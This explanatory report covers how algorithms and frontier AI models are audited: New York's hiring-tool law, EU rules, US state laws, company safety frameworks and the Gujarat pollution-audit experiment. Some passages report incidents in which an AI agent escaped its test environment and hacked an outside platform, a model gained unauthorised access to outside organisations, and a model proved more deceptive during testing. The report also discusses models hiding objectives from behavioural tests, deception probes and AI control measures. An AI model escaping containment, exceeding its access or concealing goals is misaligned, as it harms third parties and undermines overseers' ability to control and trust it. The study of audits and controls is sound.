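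Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data and may refuse to share it to protect trade secrets. One auditor described vendors as the only adversary in the process. Clients could also resist, by insisting after an audit revealed bias that they must have supplied the wrong data, or by arguing that a company that does not record race cannot discriminate by race.

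The city forbids employers and auditors to fill gaps in demographic data by guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees reported that some auditors still inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because women make up roughly half of the US population. That assumption could make the impact ratio badly wrong for a job that attracts mostly men.

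The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor does. Some prepared clients for audits, some conducted them, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified that other people's audits were sound. A few firms combined these services. Some early audits came from another department of the employer, although the rule bars employers from using their own employees as auditors. Employers choose and pay their auditors, so they can look for a lenient one.

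Nine of the interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients. So the rule became the working standard for Local Law 144, although it appears nowhere in the law. One auditor warned that the guidance on choosing data was loose enough for a dishonest firm to pick whichever records gave "stellar results".

The study covers only people who agreed to talk, and those who sell audits may benefit from a stricter law. But the interviewees' complaints about missing data and vague instructions fit the defects that Gerchick and colleagues later found in the reports.

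### Who checks the published audits?

Enforcement depended mainly on complaints. In June 2025, the head of the city's consumer and worker protection department told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

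Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline. Hotline staff misrouted 75 per cent of the calls, which never reached the department. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, especially as few applicants could recognise a violation.

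The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department's procedures required it to use its own enforcement workbook and consult the city's technology office, but it did neither.

The 17 cases were only potential violations, and a company may account for more than one, so they do not give a rate of non-compliance. They are still strong evidence that the department's checking was weak, because the rule specifies what an employer has to publish and both reviewers looked at the same companies' published audits. A precise law helped the Comptroller spot the department's mistakes, but it had not ensured that the department checked carefully.

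The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance, but its warning was about the department's work in general.

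Local Law 25 of 2026, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, calls for a report on how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further by amending its human rights law to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions from 1 January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer in Illinois can therefore break the law by using a tool that discriminates, whereas Local Law 144 penalises only a missing audit, summary or notice.

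### Broad duties for large platforms

The DSA applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that these services have had to undergo yearly audits since 2024. Under Article 37, the company pays for the audit, and the auditor examines how well the company meets a long list of duties and any voluntary codes of conduct it has joined.

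Some of the duties are as easy to check as New York's. For example, a platform must keep every advertisement it shows in a public archive until a year after the advertisement last appeared. An auditor can check this by looking up a sample of old advertisements.

The duty to assess "systemic risks" is much harder to test. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, divide these risks into four groups: the spread of illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on democratic processes, and other social harms, such as damage to public health. Platforms must consider how their data practices, content moderation, interface design and exposure to coordinated manipulation contribute to each risk, but the law does not prescribe a method.

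For every duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions, which the European Commission defined in a separate regulation on DSA audits:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks |
| Negative | The platform did not comply |

The auditor then gives an overall opinion on whether the platform meets its legal duties, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. A platform that fails one duty out of 60 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40, so readers who want to compare platforms have to go through the conclusions one by one. The Netherlands Court of Audit's rule that one serious risk is enough to fail an algorithm has the same drawback.

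DSA auditors must give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels. Lam and colleagues note that auditors must also analyse three kinds of risk before choosing their methods. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind will break the rule without safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own safeguards will fail to prevent or catch a violation, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor will miss it. If inherent and control risk are high, the auditor has to test more to keep detection risk low.

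More testing cannot make up for a missing benchmark. The DSA, for instance, requires platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation decisions in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 complaints and finds that the platform resolved 920 within a week but took more than two months to resolve the other 80. The platform would pass if the benchmark were that 90 per cent of users get an answer within a week, but fail if it were that nobody waits more than a month. Even an auditor who is almost certain of the waiting times has no legal basis for choosing between these benchmarks.

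The Commission's regulation requires the platform to give the auditor any benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then doesn't have to invent them, but the company can influence the test, much as AI standards let a lender choose its own tolerance for bias. The auditor can disagree with a benchmark in the comments, so a "positive with comments" result may mean that the platform has a small fault to correct, or that it passed a test the auditor considered too easy.

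For systemic risks, the benchmark also determines what evidence an auditor needs. A video platform might conclude that its recommendations pose little danger to teenagers with eating disorders because few users have complained. If the auditor only has to check that the platform assessed the risk, the written assessment is enough. To check whether the assessment was diligent, the auditor could open 50 test accounts registered to 15-year-olds, watch a few dieting videos on each, and record what the platform recommends next. If 30 of the accounts soon receive videos that praise starvation, the platform's assessment was inadequate.

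The number of positive and negative verdicts therefore depends on the auditors' benchmarks as well as the platforms' conduct. To check how consistent auditors are, researchers would have to compare the benchmarks that different reports use for the same duty, or give two auditors the same evidence. New York's fixed formula makes that comparison much easier, and it allowed Gerchick and colleagues to tell that a ratio above 1 departed from the rule.

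The DSA does more than the New York law to make companies act on a bad result. A platform whose audit is not fully positive has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. The platform must publish this report with the audit, and the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

Terzis and colleagues worried in 2024 that large, traditional audit firms would come to dominate this work and reduce it to standard procedures, with parts of it passing through chains of subcontractors on tight schedules. The industry was just taking shape, so they based this forecast on the law, the firms' advertising and the firms' submissions to public consultations. The DSA provides a partial safeguard by letting approved independent researchers request platforms' data to study systemic risks. They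 could, for instance, repeat the test with the teenagers' accounts and compare the results with the auditor's verdict. Researchers in New York have no such right under Local Law 144 and must rely on what employers choose to post.

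## What criteria can be used for general-purpose and frontier models?

New York's auditors could compare selection rates because a hiring tool has a single purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single intended use. A lender may use it to summarise loan files, a hospital to draft letters and a student to write code, so its developer cannot set one acceptable error rate for all of these uses.

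Criteria for general-purpose models concern the worst things a model could do and how its developer manages that risk. They matter most for frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art.

Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. For example, a model's success rate per attempt can understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a criterion says that a model must succeed in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts to break into a well-defended computer network. A model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts passes. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who uses it 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, of getting in at least once.

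Failed attempts are also weaker evidence than successful ones. A model that breaks into a system during a test has the capability, but one that fails may have been given poor prompts or too few tools, and other testers may later get it to succeed. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, so an auditor can keep the questions secret and still give the developer fair notice by publishing the threshold and the procedure in advance.

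The European standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems, so none of them provides criteria for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested a standard for these models by October 2026. Auditors therefore have to take their criteria from a code of practice, two American state laws and the developers' own policies.

### The EU Code of Practice

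The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do so in its safety and security chapter. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models more widely.

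The safety chapter contains ten commitments. A provider writes a framework for managing risk, analyses each model under it, and decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. By the time of release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Every provider has to consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. But the provider defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, much as a lender does under the AI standards.

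Some commitments are easy to check, such as the five-day deadline for a first report after a provider learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Commitment 8 contains both easy and hard requirements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. An auditor can ask for the four names and compare them with the framework. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which takes more judgment to check, and promote a "healthy risk culture", which has no obvious test. The study provides a detailed checklist only for the assignment of responsibilities, which it identified as most in need of clarification.

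The Code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the Act. A provider can rely on the Code to show compliance, but the European Commission notes that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. A signatory that follows every measure may therefore still have to persuade the AI Office that it has met Article 55, and one that departs from a measure has not automatically broken the law. Signing still has some legal value because the Commission can take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

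### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

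The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have their documents ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

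Two incidents over the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices.

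Lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both models were being tested. If the exemption applies, an auditor cannot report a poorly isolated test environment as a breach of the Act, however much damage the model did. She could still report it as a breach of the developer's framework, if the framework covers testing.

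As of late November, enforcement appears to have consisted only of requests for information. An open letter summarised by Uuk urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. Its signatories also objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. To address part of this problem, the AI Office is working on a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed the system with experts from 19 organisations in July (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

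### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

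SB 53 requires the framework to cover how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the model from theft and manages risks from its own internal use of the model, among other subjects. The law does not specify how much capability is too much or which safeguards are sufficient. Developers therefore choose most of their own commitments, which they are then legally required to keep.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers less time than SB 53 does to report incidents, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

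| Source of criteria | Easiest to check | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Framework and model reports exist, incident reports arrive on time | AI Office, with outside evaluators for some models | Closer scrutiny, and corrective orders or fines if the provider has also broken the Act |
| SB 53 | Framework published and reviewed yearly, incidents reported within 15 days | State officials receive reports, and the Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
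| RAISE Act | Framework published, incidents reported within 72 hours | New office in the financial regulator, and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Company framework with no law behind it | Whatever the company has stated precisely | The company, or a reviewer it hires | Whatever the company decides, plus any loss of reputation |

Neither state law requires an independent audit. SB 53 requires developers to describe how much they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a developer can meet this requirement by reporting that it uses few.

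### Auditing a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. A typical framework describes dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards the company will adopt before a model reaches them. Homewood and colleagues propose that each company hire outsiders to check whether it keeps these commitments. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risks if the company followed it perfectly.

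A compliance review can establish whether a company followed its own safety framework. Suppose the framework requires the company to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and requires the safety chief to approve the results before release. A reviewer can check that the tests came before the release, that the testers used the final version of the model, and that the safety chief gave approval. If the company released the model on Monday and the safety chief approved it on Thursday, the company broke its commitment, whatever the tests found. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers, although some will stay silent because they fear retaliation or want to protect their shares in the company.

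The reviewer has much less to work with when the text is loose. Homewood and colleagues give three examples:

| Wording in a framework | Problem for a reviewer | What would make it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions | The company complies whether or not it asks anyone | A condition that triggers the consultation |
| OpenAI's first framework called its risk thresholds "speculative" | The threshold may change before anyone applies it | A dated threshold and a procedure for changing it |
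| Google DeepMind expects its security measures "to evolve substantially" | No particular measure is required | Named sources for new measures, and a person who must adopt them |

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. A reviewer would have had to choose between these readings before judging whether OpenAI had complied.

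SB 53 may make this problem worse. A company that promises "we will delay release until two outside laboratories confirm the safeguards" risks a fine if it releases with one confirmation, while a company that promises to "consider appropriate external input" risks almost nothing. The law limits the temptation to make weak promises by requiring every framework to address certain subjects, but a company can address them vaguely. Customers and insurers might reward firmer promises if they can distinguish them from vague ones.

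Companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer covered certain company insiders who might try to steal a model. Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks because the field changes quickly, and SB 53 now requires them to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days. A reviewer should still use the version in force when the company made the decision under review and report any recent changes that made it easier to comply. Homewood and colleagues note that the criteria can also shift because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released.

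They suggest several remedies, including "if-then" commitments that tie a particular test result to a particular action. Their simplest suggestion, which may also be the most useful, is for the reviewer to list every commitment that was too vague to test. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments, of which the company kept 22, broke three and worded 15 too vaguely to test. Readers learn far more from "kept 22 of the 25 testable commitments, and 15 could not be tested" than from "largely compliant", and the company has a reason to write the next version more precisely.

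Reviews could also vary in depth. Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" version in which a large accounting firm reads the framework and the organisation chart, and the company announces only that a review took place. In their "comprehensive" version, accountants and AI specialists turn the framework into detailed controls and examine technical evidence. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

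### How much confidence a review can give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell a light review from a thorough one. It calls for auditors to check companies against regulation and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and to choose some of the tests themselves. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers, led the work.

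| Level | Estimated effort | A conclusion it could support | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | The company followed its release procedure for this model, and the auditor reproduced its tests | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
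| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous access, several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels were not yet feasible.

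For a compliance review, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on the company's claim that staff followed the framework, so she can find contradictions in its documents but cannot confirm what happened. The levels also don't measure how strict the criteria are, so an auditor could establish with very high assurance that a company had kept a promise only to "consider" the risks.

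Public examples are scarce. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to outside compliance reviews. In October 2024, Anthropic had disclosed that it completed some evaluations three days late and left out some basic prompting techniques. The delay clearly breached the deadline in its policy, but the omission probably mattered more because it could have made the model look less capable than it was. In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. The review covered only this argument about risk, so it did not determine whether Anthropic had followed its whole framework.

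### Safety cases

A safety case is a document that argues that a model is safe for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and other dangerous installations.

Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model will not materially help anyone build a biological weapon. It might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and support this with tests by biologists. If the model has the knowledge, the developer needs a different argument, perhaps that a filter blocks dangerous answers and withstands determined attacks, and that thieves cannot copy the model and remove the filter. Under a checklist, the developer could pass separate items for testing, filtering and security without anyone asking whether the three together support the claim. In a safety case, weak security would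 also undermine the argument about the filter.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. An auditor could check whether these reviews took place, and then whether the evidence supports each step. The second check is close to an adequacy review. At AAL-2 in the AVERI scheme, auditors verify most or all aspects of a company's safety cases.

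Two auditors may judge the same safety case differently, which is its weakness as a criterion. Each safety case makes a different argument, and the developer chooses the claim, the evidence and how much doubt to tolerate. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the claims that every developer must defend and how much risk may remain, while letting developers choose how to argue for those claims. Auditors would then have a stable criterion without having to apply an old checklist to a new kind of model.

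Internal standards can affect a developer's decisions even without an outside auditor. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. But outsiders could not tell how far the model had fallen short, or whether OpenAI would have applied its standards as strictly under more pressure from competitors.

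### Can tests of behaviour verify these claims?

In May 2026, two researchers at Lexsi Labs challenged the evidence on which most of these criteria depend. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue as follows:

1. Laws and policies increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not slip out of human control and has no catastrophic capabilities.
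2. Outside evaluators mostly observe the model's answers and actions in tests.
3. A model that hides an objective during tests can produce the same record as a model that never had one.
4. Such tests therefore cannot verify that the objective is absent.

They accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability, but they object to using these tests to claim that something is absent from a model's inner workings.

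The first premise is the weakest. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk, follow that description and report incidents, but it does not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu infer that requirement from what would have to be true for a company's report to be meaningful, and they concede that a developer can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains. They checked only four of their 21 laws and policies against the primary texts. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The premise is more convincing as a description of readers, who may well assume that a published risk assessment means somebody has ruled these dangers out.

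The second premise is largely accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute gets some access to the inner workings of certain models, but most outside evaluations rely on the models' behaviour.

The third premise holds for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, and it is less clear how far real models come close to that. Let *h* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and *q* the probability that a model with one would pass the tests. If a model without one always passes, then the probability of a hidden objective after a pass is

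*hq* / (*hq* + 1 − *h*)

If *h* is 10 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, a pass reduces the probability to about 2 per cent. If concealment is perfect, *q* is 100 per cent and the probability stays at 10 per cent. Behavioural tests therefore provide some evidence unless concealment is perfect, but an auditor who doesn't know *q* cannot tell how much. Running more tests may not help, because a model that can detect one test may be able to detect them all.

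Researchers can estimate *q* by training hidden objectives into models and asking auditors who don't know the answer to find them. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such experiment, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better than a team without access to the model's data. These experiments can show that a method misses planted objectives, but a method that finds them may still miss objectives that develop on their own in training, because those may be harder to find.

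Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, starting with voluntary pilots. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. An auditor would still face many false alarms if deception were rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a million responses would produce 950 to 990 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones.

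Their pilot would combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence, so that the result does not depend on a single method. It accepts only claims that a verifier can test on fresh examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", which is a claim about behaviour. The pilot could show whether internal evidence is reproducible, but it would not yet verify the claim that motivated it, that a model has no hidden objective. They also expect the full method to be infeasible for the largest models for now.

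The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu's argument is for the developer to make a different claim. Under an approach called AI control, the developer assumes that the model may have harmful objectives and argues that safeguards would still prevent serious damage. For example, the developer could limit the model's permissions, have a second system check its actions, and let testers instruct a model to attack these defences. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control addresses a different question from the one developers must answer under the laws. That answer depends on their first premise. Article 55 and SB 53 require developers to manage risk, which leaves room for a control argument.

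Auditing control measures still requires evidence that the safeguards work, and the agent that reached Hugging Face from a test environment shows that developers can misjudge them. An auditor can at least attack a safeguard and record whether the attack succeeds. For hidden objectives, she can report which tests the model passed and how often those tests detect planted objectives, without certifying that the model has no hidden objectives.

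## What makes an auditor's verdict reliable?

Suppose a criterion allows a lender's approval rates for creditworthy applicants in any two groups to differ by at most five percentage points. One auditor reads the lender's own test report, which gives a gap of four points, and passes the model. She lacks the training to notice that the report leaves out applications made at branches. Another auditor draws her own sample of loan applications, finds a gap of seven points and fails the model. A third auditor also finds a gap of seven points, but his firm gets a quarter of its income from the lender. The lender asks him to exclude one branch that it calls untypical. He does so, the gap falls to 4.8 points, and he passes the model.

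The criterion was the same each time. The verdict depended on the auditor's skill, access to evidence and source of income.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards appeared strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, their teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

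Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

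- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

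Under the old rules, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below the limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut it most.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay them. A lack of skill therefore cannot explain most of the false reports.

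The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe an auditor it had not chosen. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, auditors would have a reason to skip the work.

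### Opinion shopping and AI

AI auditors face a conflict of interest because their clients usually choose and pay them, a problem that auditors of hiring systems in New York have complained about. The EU AI Act also generally lets a provider choose the notified body that assesses its system.

A client can benefit from choosing its own auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the loan model is a borderline case, and each of five auditors independently has a 60 per cent chance of failing it. If the lender asks all five for a preliminary view, the chance that at least one would pass the model is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. The lender can then hire that auditor, a practice known as opinion shopping. A reader who sees only the final report cannot tell how many auditors the lender approached, so requiring the lender to disclose the number would help. Lam and colleagues list stronger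 measures, including government selection of auditors, a ban on auditors selling other services to the clients they audit, and legal liability for false assurance.

Gujarat's repeat checks would work for AI where the criterion is precise. Two auditors can recompute an impact ratio or count missing log entries and expect the same answer. The lender can also preserve the exact version of the model, which makes it easier to recheck than a factory chimney, whose emissions change from day to day. But if two auditors disagree about whether a model's accuracy is "appropriate", the regulator has no correct measurement to check their answers against. Paying them for agreement would only encourage each to guess what the other will say.

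Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. The experiment's sample included 42 audit firms in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and outside reviews of frontier developers are still rare. A random choice between two or three firms gives little protection, especially if one of them already works for the developer.

Truthful reports are also more likely to change behavior when they have consequences. Gujarat's plants presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on better information. A more accurate bias audit in New York would put less pressure on an employer, because the law sets no pass mark. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

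### Who checks the certifiers?

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces both sets of requirements in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

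To protect independence, ISO/IEC 42006 forbids a certifier from advising its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also can't do a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". It can teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, but it can't recommend a specific solution. It can't outsource the certification audit to another company.

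Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year of experience with AI systems, 24 hours of training, and recent experience auditing management systems. An auditor could meet the AI requirement by working on chatbots for a year without ever testing a credit model, so the certifier has to make sure that the team as a whole knows the client's technology and business. To lead a team, an auditor normally needs experience of at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but during a transition period information security audits count instead.

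An accreditation body then checks the certifier. According to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, each EU member state has one such body, which assesses certifiers against international standards. In NABCB's document review, the certifier states which of its procedures meets each requirement, and the assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. Accreditors can also observe audits.

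These checks can establish that a certifier has qualified staff and a policy on conflicts of interest. They are less likely to reveal an auditor who overlooks faults to keep a client, because she knows when someone is watching. The engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' work without warning, which is much harder to prepare for. The auditors there also had qualifications and could lose their licences, yet many of their reports were false.

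Lam and colleagues call the underlying problem a "regress of mistrust," a phrase from the scholar Michael Power. People who distrust a company have to trust its auditor, and if they distrust the auditor, they need someone to audit the auditor. Accreditation adds a body with public authority to this chain, but the lender still chooses and pays the certifier.

The standards also limit what a certificate can claim. It must identify which version of the statement of applicability (the client's list of controls) the certifier used, and state that it does not authorise labels on products, processes or services. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

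### The supply of notified bodies

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess certain high-risk systems. DATUREX's *Recital 126* (2024), which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, lists independence, competence, freedom from conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity. Article 35 requires the Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out, which providers can use to check whether a body may assess their kind of system.

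The supply of notified bodies depends on national governments, because an authority in each country must designate them. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing these authorities, which could delay assessments of medical devices that use AI. A shortage of notified bodies would make opinion shopping harder, since providers would have to take whichever body had time. But it would also pressure the bodies to finish each assessment quickly.

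### What must a notified body inspect?

A scandal over breast implants led the EU's Court of Justice to examine how much a notified body has to check. The French company PIP sold implants under an EU certification scheme and appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland as the notified body to assess its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

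Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, as PIP was insolvent. She argued that its delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the Court of Justice what the EU's medical devices directive required of TÜV Rheinland. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), in case C-219/15, interpreted these duties as follows:

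| Action | Did the directive require it? |
|---|---|
| Examine the product's design file and the quality system | Yes |
| Inspect the manufacturer's premises and make periodic inspections | Yes |
| Visit unannounced, examine devices or examine business records | Not as a general duty |
| Take all steps necessary to meet its obligations | Yes, if evidence indicates that a device may not comply |

The Court of Justice reasoned that notified bodies need some discretion but could not do their job if they were free to ignore warning signs. However, a body may never see a warning sign if it doesn't look where one is likely to be. PIP's invoices might have triggered a duty to investigate, but TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to read them. Requiring bodies to read every client's invoices would make assessments slower and more expensive, and they would usually find nothing. Unannounced checks of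 a random sample, as in Gujarat, would cost less and still give manufacturers a reason to be honest.

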